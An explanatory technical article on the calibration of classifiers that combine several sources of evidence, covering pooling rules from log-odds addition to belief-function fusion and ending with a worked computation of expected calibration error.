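# Calibration of classifiers that combine several kinds of evidence: measuring expected calibration error and weighing it against accuracy

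## What calibration means for a classifier that combines evidence

A classifier is a program or statistical model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as junk or ordinary email. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and the probability of the chosen class is the classifier's confidence. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the chosen class is correct. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and the same holds at other confidence levels.

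Many classifiers use more than one kind of evidence. A source is a single input of evidence, such as a blood test, an image model's output, a document or another model's answer. A combined classifier has an output that depends on two or more sources. For example, a hospital may want a diagnosis based on both a patient's clinical record and an X-ray. A car may use a camera, a radar and a laser scanner to detect pedestrians. A company may put one question to several language models and merge their answers into one.

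### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration as an equation, which in plain notation is

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". Out of 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. The equation describes groups of cases, so no single verdict can satisfy or violate it. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the British weather service's explanation of its forecasts. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but in the long run it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

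With three or more classes, the equation covers only the class that the classifier chose. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and distinguish it from two other conditions. Classwise calibration requires the probability of each class to match that class's frequency. Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match, so that when a classifier of iris flowers outputs 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the three species turn up in those proportions. Silva Filho and colleagues constructed 40 cases that satisfy classwise calibration, yet the verdicts with 40% confidence are right only 35% of the time. Many papers test only confidence calibration but call it simply "calibration".

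Calibration matters because people and machines act on a classifier's probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed case, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to raise the alarm only when the probability of the condition exceeds 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. How well this policy works depends on whether about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 actually have the condition.

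### Why accuracy is a separate matter

Suppose a classifier sorts a clinic's patients into ill and healthy with 90% accuracy, but reports 99% confidence every time. Based on that confidence, the clinic would expect 10 errors in 1,000 patients, but it would get 100.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring all evidence. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the classifier gives every patient the base rate (each class's share of all cases) of 10% ill and 90% healthy. It always chooses "healthy" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but it never finds an ill patient. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a weather forecaster who does the same, announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning, and who is well calibrated but "clearly useless as a forecaster". DeGroot and Fienberg say this forecaster lacks refinement. Roughly,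 one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if their probabilities are spread further towards 0 and 1.

A third classifier could also be 90% accurate and do much better than either. Suppose it gives 98% confidence to its predictions for 800 of the 1,000 patients and 58% to those for the other 200, and both figures are correct. It makes 16 errors in the first group and 84 in the second, so a doctor who rechecks only the second group will see most of the errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue for this reason that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable.

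Tests of language models show the same separation, though they need careful reading. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the answers by the mean squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. But its score matches that of the top-ranked Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so this is weak evidence. The bottom of the ranking gives stronger evidence, since five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random among the four options and gives each guess a 25% chance.

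### The reliability diagram

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so they first group the cases into confidence bands, such as 50–59% and 60–69% (most papers call them bins). Each band becomes one point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier has all its points on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because the verdicts in that band are right less often than their confidence implies, and a point above it indicates underconfidence.

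In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its probability of success on each. They then removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear formulation. The model attempted the remaining 87 and solved nine.

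| Probability of success given in advance | Conjectures | Mean probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

All five points lie far below the diagonal. Overall, the mean probability was 0.617, but the share solved was only 0.103. The probabilities were far too high to use as probabilities, but they were still of some use for deciding which problem to try first. The share solved rises from band to band, except in the last band, which contains only one conjecture, and a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. With only nine successes, the shares in the upper bands are rough, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

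When reading these diagrams, it helps to check which probability is on the horizontal axis. In two-class problems it is often the probability of a particular class, such as "ill". An overconfident classifier then has points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because its probabilities are too extreme at both ends. It also helps to look for the number of cases in each band, which the basic diagram leaves out. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, warn that the spread of the forecasts and the choice of bands both make the diagram hard to judge by eye.

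### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Evidence is easier to combine as log-odds than as probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.4. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

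A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one class. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the case belongs to the class, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case does not. If a test comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Bayes's rule says how evidence should change a probability. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If a patient's probability of illness is 0.8, the odds are 4, and a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 4 × 3 = 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. In natural logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, 1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5. Each further source of evidence adds its own term, provided that the sources are independent within each class. Among ill patients, and separately among healthy patients, one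 test result must carry no information about the next.

### What is special about several sources

That condition often fails because sources overlap. Suppose the positive test also appears in a referral letter, and the classifier treats the letter as fresh evidence. It multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 36, or a probability of about 97%. The repeated result adds no information, so 92% of such patients will be ill, as before. Naive Bayes classifiers assume that all their inputs are independent. *Predicting queue wait time probabilities for multi-scale computing* describes how correlated inputs usually skew the probabilities towards 0 or 1, even where the choice of class stays sound.

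Sources also differ in quality, and the better one may change from case to case. A camera detects pedestrians well at noon but poorly in fog. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. This works only if the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Some sources may be missing, as when a patient arrives without an X-ray, and a confidence that was right for complete records may then be too high. Sources can also conflict. If a blood test suggests infection but the X-ray looks clear, the right confidence depends on how often each has been correct in similar conflicts, which may be rare in the data.

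Sources can also differ in scale, so that a score of 0.7 from one means something different from a 0.7 from another. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) pairs an image classifier for a particular task with general models such as CLIP, which match pictures to written descriptions. On unfamiliar data the task classifier tends to be somewhat overconfident, while the raw similarity scores of the general models translate into almost equal probabilities for all classes. A simple average of the two would therefore mostly follow the task classifier, even where the general models were more accurate.

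Language models complicate calibration because their confidence can be measured in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three: the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Builders also can't simply look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration in the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

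Calibrating each source separately does not generally make their combination calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg considered the average of two calibrated forecasters, one who is always certain and always right, and one who always gives the base rate. If it rains on half of all days, their average forecast is a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. The average is underconfident because it favors the correct outcome every time with only 75% confidence.

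*A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) goes further with an example of two experts who only ever give a probability of 1/4 or 3/4. In 16 typical cases, both give 3/4 nine times and both give 1/4 once, and the event happens in all ten of those cases. In the other six, the experts disagree and the event never happens. Each expert is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in nine of the twelve cases where they say 3/4 and in one of the four where they say 1/4. A listener who hears both experts knows the outcome for certain, but averaging their probabilities gives 1/4 in the case where both say 1/4, even though the event is sure to happen. Real sources seldom behave so oddly, but the right confidence for a combination still depends on how their outputs occur together, which tests of each source alone cannot reveal.

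### How the measure developed

The study of calibration began with weather forecasts. In 1920 the meteorologist Hallenbeck sorted 123 forecasts of rain into ten probability bands and counted how often it rained in each. In the 40–49% band, rain followed 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53%. By the 1970s American forecasters routinely gave probabilities, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could do this reliably. DeGroot and Fienberg then developed much of the theory and proved that a broad family of forecast scores splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. In 2015 Naeini and colleagues introduced expected calibration error (ECE), now the standard measure in machine learning. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across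 confidence bands, weighted by each band's share of the cases.

Guo and colleagues made the measure popular in 2017. They found that a small neural network of 1990s design had a mean confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network of their own day was more accurate but clearly overconfident. Later studies showed that better networks are not always worse calibrated, as people had believed for some years. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found the newest among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that still newer designs were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On four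 sets of medical images, the ranking depended on the type of network and not on its generation.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 and found a mean confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The direction of the error depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions. A combined classifier may therefore take in one overconfident source and one underconfident source, and the two may reverse when the questions get harder.

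## How the rule for combining sources affects confidence

Every rule for merging probabilities contains an assumption about how much the sources overlap. A small example shows how much depends on that assumption.

### Two sources that agree

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and two tests each report either an 80% or a 20% probability of illness. Each test is calibrated, so it favours the correct class for 80% of patients. For one patient, both tests report 80%.

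If the second test copies the first, it adds no information, and 80% of such patients are ill. If the tests are independent within each class, both are right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of patients and both are wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94.1%.

Each source gives 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%, in both situations. Averaging the probabilities gives 80% in both.

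| Rule | Second test | Confidence when the tests agree | Accuracy when they agree | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds | Copy | 94.1% | 80% | 80% | 0.141 |
| Adding log-odds | Independent | 94.1% | 94.1% | 80% | 0 |
| Averaging | Copy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Averaging | Independent | 80% | 94.1% | 80% | 0.096 |

When one test is a copy of the other, the two always agree, so adding log-odds gives a confidence 14.1 percentage points too high for every patient. Independent tests disagree on 32% of patients. For these patients, both rules correctly give 50%, and the class is chosen at random. Averaging gives a confidence 14.1 points too low only for the other 68%, so its expected calibration error is 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.096. Accuracy is 80% in all four rows, so comparing the rules on accuracy alone would show no difference.

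Real sources mostly lie between these extremes. Suppose the second test copies the first for a random half of the patients and is independent for the rest. The tests agree on 84% of patients and are right in 85.7% of those cases. For those cases, adding log-odds gives a confidence 8.4 percentage points too high, and averaging gives one 5.7 points too low. On the log-odds scale, the correct combined confidence is 1.29 times that of a single test, compared with 1 for a copy and 2 for independent tests. Much of the research on combining forecasts is about finding that multiplier.

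### Adding log-odds

For k sources that report probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and a base rate π, the naive Bayes rule is

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₁) + … + log-odds(pₖ) − (k − 1) × log-odds(π).

Every source has already taken the base rate into account, so the last term makes sure the combination counts it only once. In the clinic the base rate is 50%, so its log-odds are 0 and the term disappears. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives three conditions under which the rule is exact for two sources: both reports are calibrated, both start from the same base rate, and the observations behind them are independent given the outcome.

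Leaving out the base rate when multiplying odds can make the combined probability much too low if a class is rare. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two independent tests each raise a patient's probability to 40%. Each test gives odds of 2/3, and multiplying them gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%, which is lower than either test alone. Correcting for the base rate multiplies the combined odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%.

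Once the rule accounts for the base rate, the usual error is overconfidence from overlapping sources, and it grows with the number of sources. If the rule treats five copies of an 80% report as independent, it gives 99.9% confidence. Anyone who polls several language models runs this risk, since models that learned the same mistake from the same web pages would count as independent sources.

### Averaging probabilities

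The linear pool is a weighted average,

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ,

with positive weights that sum to 1. It is right for copies. For calibrated sources that differ, it can't be right. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, which means that its probabilities are not spread out enough.

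A short calculation shows why. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let m be the weighted average, and let E stand for the mean over all cases. If a source is calibrated, the event happens with frequency pᵢ whenever the source reports pᵢ, so E[Y·pᵢ] = E[pᵢ²]. If m were calibrated too, E[Y·m] would equal E[m²]. But some algebra gives

E[Y·m] − E[m²] = E[w₁(p₁ − m)² + … + wₖ(pₖ − m)²].

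The right-hand side measures how much the sources disagree, and it is zero only if they never do. Whenever it is positive, the frequency of the event rises too steeply with m, which means the average is underconfident. In the clinic with independent tests, the best-fitting line rises by about 1.47 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the average, whereas a calibrated forecast would have a slope of 1. This underconfidence holds over all cases together, but a single confidence band can behave differently, as in DeGroot's example, where both experts give a probability of 1/4 and the event is certain.

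The theorem assumes calibrated sources, but in practice many are overconfident. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the theory to forecasts of quantities such as temperature and found, roughly, that linear pooling tends to spread forecasts out more over the possible outcomes. They point out that this helps explain why averaging works, since it widens forecasts that were too narrow. In a classifier, averaging can likewise cancel part of the sources' overconfidence.

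### Averaging log-odds

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted average on the log-odds scale,

log-odds(p) = w₁ × log-odds(p₁) + … + wₖ × log-odds(pₖ),

again with weights that sum to 1. With more than two classes, one raises each source's probability for a class to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the classes sum to 1.

When two sources both report 80%, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%, which is underconfident if the sources are independent. The pools give different results when the sources disagree. For reports of 99% and 50%, the linear pool gives 74.5% and the logarithmic pool 90.9%. For 80% and 0.1%, they give 40% and 6%. A source near 0 or 1 therefore has far more influence in the logarithmic pool, and a source at exactly 0 forces the result to 0.

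*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also describes a theoretical trade-off between the two pools. The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the sources update on new shared evidence before pooling or the pool updates afterwards. The linear pool lacks this property, but it gives the same result whether classes are merged before or after pooling, as when a hospital combines "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" into one class. The logarithmic pool generally does not.

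In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) trained separate networks, each on one kind of input. They compared averaging the networks' probabilities with averaging their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Averaging logits amounts to a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

Their first data set was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each test case was an artificial pair of different photographs from the same class, one for each network. The second data set, CREMA-D, contains clips of actors expressing emotions, with sound for one network and video for the other. They weakened some networks by training them on less data. The table shows ECE for six of their eight set-ups, with one network per source and no recalibration.

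| Data, with the share used to train each network | ECE of each network alone | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs, 3% and 97% | 0.334 and 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.216 |
| ImageNet pairs, 50% and 50% | 0.117 and 0.117 | 0.024 | 0.121 |
| CREMA-D, sound 100%, video 100% | 0.243 and 0.141 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| CREMA-D, sound 33%, video 100% | 0.296 and 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.077 |
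| CREMA-D, sound 100%, video 10% | 0.243 and 0.344 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| CREMA-D, sound 100%, video 33% | 0.243 and 0.474 | 0.260 | 0.128 |

Averaging logits gave a lower ECE than averaging probabilities in five of the eight set-ups, and again in five of eight when the ensembles had ten networks. Its largest advantages were on the ImageNet pairs. Two separate photographs of the same class are close to independent given the class, and averaging probabilities should be most underconfident in that case. Averaging logits should also be underconfident there if the networks are calibrated. These networks were not calibrated, and if they were overconfident, that would partly cancel the underconfidence from averaging. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so we can't tell from the table whether this happened.

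The last two rows show the opposite danger. The video network was badly calibrated, and in the final row averaging the logits did worse than using the sound network alone. This is probably because an overconfident network has large logits, which can outweigh the other network's, whereas it can contribute at most 0.5 to an average of two probabilities. Averaging logits may still be the better choice for accuracy, since it was the more accurate method on CREMA-D at every ensemble size from two to eight.

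The linear pool did better in a test on language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined pairs of weaker models and compared each pair with a benchmark for its group. With fitted weights, the linear pool matched or beat the benchmark's ECE for 772 of 1,121 pairs (69%), while the log-odds pool did so for 291 (26%). The weights minimized the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so neither pool was tuned for ECE. Together, the two studies give no reason to prefer one kind of average in every case.

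### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

Because averages of good forecasts tend to be underconfident, forecasters often push them towards 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. The simplest way is to multiply the mean log-odds by a factor d:

log-odds(p) = d × (log-odds(p₁) + … + log-odds(pₖ))/k.

This rule is the logarithmic pool with equal weights when d = 1. When d = k, it adds the log-odds without correcting for the base rate. The clinic whose second test is a copy half the time needs d = 1.29.

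Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities and passes the result through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. If both parameters are 1, the curve is a straight line and the average is unchanged. If both are 3, the curve is S-shaped, so 50% stays the same but 80% becomes 94.2%, almost exactly the right value for two independent tests. In practice, one fits the weights and parameters to past cases.

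*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, found that extremizing the mean log-odds by multiplying it significantly improved the system's forecasts. A similar correction to the plain average of the probabilities worked slightly better.

Extremizing the average backfires when the sources share too much information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an example, adapted here to two loan officers. Both start with no idea of the default rate, and each has seen two similar loans. One saw two defaults and gives a 75% probability of default. The other saw one default and one repayment and gives 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If the four loans were all different, the combined record is three defaults in four, which justifies 66.7%, so extremizing is correct. If both officers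 saw one of the defaults, the combined record is only two defaults in three, which justifies 60%, so the average is already too extreme.

Studies of human forecasters fit this account. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of highly knowledgeable "superforecasters" often needs little or no extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) adds that forecasts from widely different sources need a lot of extremizing.

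Extremizing also backfires when it pushes forecasts away from the wrong point. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain is more extreme there than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Doubling the log-odds of a 40% forecast lowers it to 31%, which is the same mistake as leaving out the base rate. They therefore define extremizing as a move away from the base rate.

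A third cause is sources that are already too confident. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of averaged language-model forecasts by √3, a fixed factor from earlier work that was meant to correct the models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent, with a 61% rise in squared error on a test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1.

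*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) fitted the factor to the forecasts of a group of language-model agents. On one set of questions the best value was 0.562, so those forecasts needed shrinking. The fitted values differed substantially between question sets, so a factor from one system or subject is unreliable for another. It is safer to estimate the factor on held-out cases similar to those the classifier will be used on.

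### Logistic regression on the source scores

A logistic regression lets the data choose the weights:

log-odds(p) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds(p₁) + … + bₖ × log-odds(pₖ).

Adding log-odds, averaging them and extremizing the average each correspond to particular weights. The constant b₀ accounts for the base rate. Given enough patients from the clinic, the fitted weights would be about 1 each for independent tests and 0.65 each when one test copies the other half the time. When one test always copies the other, only the sum of the weights matters, and it would be 1.

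For a closely related model with k interchangeable sources, Lichtendahl and colleagues derived a weight of 1/((k − 1)ρ + 1) for each source's evidence, where ρ is the correlation between the sources' information. For two sources, the weight falls from 1 when ρ is 0 to 1/2 when ρ is 1. The base rate gets a negative weight, which removes the repeated counting.

They tested several rules on 1,056,724 home loans, of which 8.5% ended in default, and on 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The sources were three statistical models that used the same data: a regularized logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They fitted the weights using only predictions for cases outside the source models' training data, because a model looks more reliable on its training cases than it is, and including those cases would give it too much weight.

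| Method | Log loss, loans | Log loss, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single source (XGBoost) | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed average | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Mean log-odds times a fitted factor | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' fitted model | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, and lower is better. The equal-weight average did worse than XGBoost alone on both data sets, but the average with fitted weights did not. The beta-transformed average did worse than the fitted average it was meant to improve. Lichtendahl and colleagues question S-shaped corrections in general, because in their model such a curve suits only negatively correlated sources, which are rare. Their own model had the lowest log loss, but by a tiny margin, and they chose one of its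 settings by its score on the test cases. Its three weights sum to 1.06 for loans and 1.08 for cars, as expected when sources have nearly the same information.

A fitted regression should be close to calibrated on new cases that resemble the fitting data. With few cases and many sources, it can overfit and become overconfident, and its weights become outdated if the overlap between sources changes. Because it adds up a separate contribution from each source, it also can't represent some patterns, such as DeGroot's example, where the event happens exactly when the two experts agree.

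### Neural fusion of features

A neural network can combine sources before they become probabilities. In late fusion, one network per source turns its input into a list of numbers called features. The classifier joins the lists and computes

p = softmax(W × [f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂)] + b),

where f₁ and f₂ are the networks, W and b are weights learned in training, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Other designs let the networks exchange information earlier.

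Fusion relies on training data that show how the sources occur together, and on new cases that follow the same pattern. It does not require the sources to be independent. Fusion should help most when the meaning depends on the combination of sources, as in the Hateful Memes benchmark, where a classifier has to interpret the picture and caption together. But even on this benchmark, Burenko and Vetrov found that late fusion was only slightly more accurate than the text network alone (72.4% versus 71.3%).

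A fused network may learn mostly from the source that is quickest to learn and make little use of a better one. On CREMA-D, plain late fusion was 56.7% accurate, while an ensemble of two video-only networks reached 62.8%. The best of six training methods designed to balance the sources reached 65.0%, and averaging the logits of a sound network and a video network reached 71.1%. Fusion did better than averaging on two-class sentiment in CMU-MOSEI, a collection of videos with transcripts, where an ensemble of late-fusion networks was 80.0% accurate, against 77.2% for averaged logits.

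These comparisons concern accuracy. Burenko and Vetrov measured ECE for the averaged networks but not for the fused ones. It is hard to predict whether a fused network will be overconfident or underconfident, since this varies with the network's design. Overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence when the network has memorized its training cases or a source it relies on fails.

### Belief functions and evidential fusion

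A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. Belief-function methods distinguish these cases. For each source, they assign a belief to every class and the remainder to an uncertainty mass u, so that the beliefs and u sum to 1. In evidential deep learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. The belief in a class is eₖ/S and u is K/S, where S is the total evidence plus K. Evidence of 8 for "drone" and 0 for "background" gives a belief of 0.8 in a drone and a u of 0.2. Sharing u equally between the classes gives a 90% probability of a drone.

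The classic way to combine such opinions is Dempster's rule, which multiplies them and discards the part where they contradict each other. The rule assumes that the sources are independent. Two opinions that each have a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 combine to a belief of 0.96 and an uncertainty of 0.04. If one source copies the other, the rule counts the same evidence twice, as adding log-odds does.

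For dependent sources, averaging belief fusion is more suitable. It weights each source's belief by the other's uncertainty:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), and u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

Two identical opinions now stay unchanged when combined, but the rule handles conflict between confident sources poorly. If one source assigns a belief of 0.9 to "drone" and the other assigns 0.9 to "background", the result is 0.45 for each, with an uncertainty u of only 0.1. Discounted belief fusion first measures the conflict C by multiplying the first source's belief in each class by the second's belief in every other class and adding up the products. In its standard form, it then multiplies all beliefs by 1 − C and adds the belief removed to u. Here C is 0.81, so u rises to 0.83.

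Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, compared several ways of combining evidence from a colour camera and a thermal camera to detect drones. Their data set has 318 paired recordings, 91 of them for testing. They trained one detector with an evidential output for each camera and repeated the training three times. On the test recordings, discounted fusion and the colour camera alone both had a mean ECE of 0.057, compared with 0.082 for the thermal camera alone and 0.055 for a plain average of the beliefs. Fusion did find and locate drones better. On a score that combines box overlap with a penalty for missed drones, it reached 0.670, compared with 0.598 for colour and 0.604 for thermal.

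Discounted and undiscounted fusion gave identical results because the conflict C stayed below about one in eight million on every frame. A drone is visible in 94–99% of the frames, and the two detectors agreed whenever both found something. When one found nothing, the system recorded complete ignorance, which by definition can't conflict with anything. The study therefore doesn't show whether discounting helps when cameras disagree.

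The low ECE may be misleading for the same reason. Frames with a drone outnumber empty ones by about 73 to 1 in the test set, and as Suttorp and colleagues point out, a detector that is confidently right most of the time looks well calibrated on such data. Fusion recognized only 69% of the empty frames, compared with 94% for the colour camera and 89% for the thermal camera. On the hardest recordings, where the drone's heat blends into the background, fusion's ECE rose to 0.178, worse than the colour camera's 0.141.

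The table below gives the error to look for first with each rule.

| Rule | Assumption | Expected error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds | Sources are independent within each class and share a known base rate | Overconfident when sources overlap | Accuracy falls short of confidence where sources agree, and the gap grows with each source added |
| Averaging probabilities | Sources carry the same information | Underconfident when calibrated sources differ | Accuracy exceeds confidence where sources agree |
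| Averaging log-odds | Sources carry the same information, and none is badly overconfident | Underconfident with calibrated sources, overconfident if one extreme source dominates | Confident errors occur where one source is near 0 or 1 and the others are not |
| Extremized average | The factor suits the overlap, the base rate and the sources' own calibration | Overconfident if the factor is too large | The best factor on held-out cases is smaller than the one in use |
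| Logistic regression on scores | Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, and new cases resemble the fitting data | Small at first, overconfident after overfitting or a change in the sources | Calibration is good on the fitting data and worse on later cases |
| Neural fusion | Training data show how the sources occur together | Varies by network, often overconfident after overfitting | Held-out accuracy falls short of confidence, sometimes even of the best single source's accuracy |
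| Dempster's rule | Sources are independent | Overconfident when sources overlap | Uncertainty shrinks each time a source repeats another |
| Averaging belief fusion | Sources are dependent and rarely in strong conflict | Too little uncertainty when confident sources conflict | The uncertainty mass stays low on cases where the sources contradict each other |

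## Computing expected calibration error

The two tests in the clinic gave only a few different confidence values, so their expected calibration error (ECE) took one line of arithmetic. But most combined classifiers give almost every case its own confidence value. An analyst then has to group the cases before computing ECE, and the grouping affects the result.

### Definition and procedure

In theory, ECE is an average over every case the classifier might meet:

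ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ].

E again stands for the mean over all cases, and the outer pair of bars drops the sign of the difference. The standard estimate uses k confidence bands in place of exact confidence values:

ECE ≈ (n₁/N) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|.

N is the total number of cases. In the first band, n₁ is the number of cases, acc₁ is the accuracy and conf₁ is the mean confidence. The calculation has five steps.

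1. Fix the event that the probability refers to. This is usually "the chosen class is correct", but it can also be membership of a particular class, such as "the patient is ill". A combined classifier also needs a rule for ties, because sources that cancel out can leave two classes at 50% each.
2. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training the sources, fitting their weights or recalibrating the result.
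3. Choose the confidence bands and put each case in one of them.
4. Compute the accuracy and the mean confidence in each band.
5. Take the absolute gap between the two, multiply it by the band's share of the cases, and add up the results.

The cases used in the second step should represent the population on which the classifier will be used, as well as being independent of the fitting data. Fan, Pennello and colleagues (2025) ask for such representative cases in *Calzone*, which describes calibration software from the US Food and Drug Administration. For a combined classifier, the sources available for each case should also reflect that population. If a third of future patients will arrive without an X-ray, about a third of the test patients should lack one too.

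In the fourth step, some analysts use the band's midpoint instead of its mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can make even a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated by up to half the width of a band.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier gives verdicts on 1,000 held-out cases.

| Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Share × absolute gap |
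|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.0010 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.0045 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.0160 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 450 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.0450 |
| Sum of the last column (ECE) | 1,000 | | | | 0.0715 |

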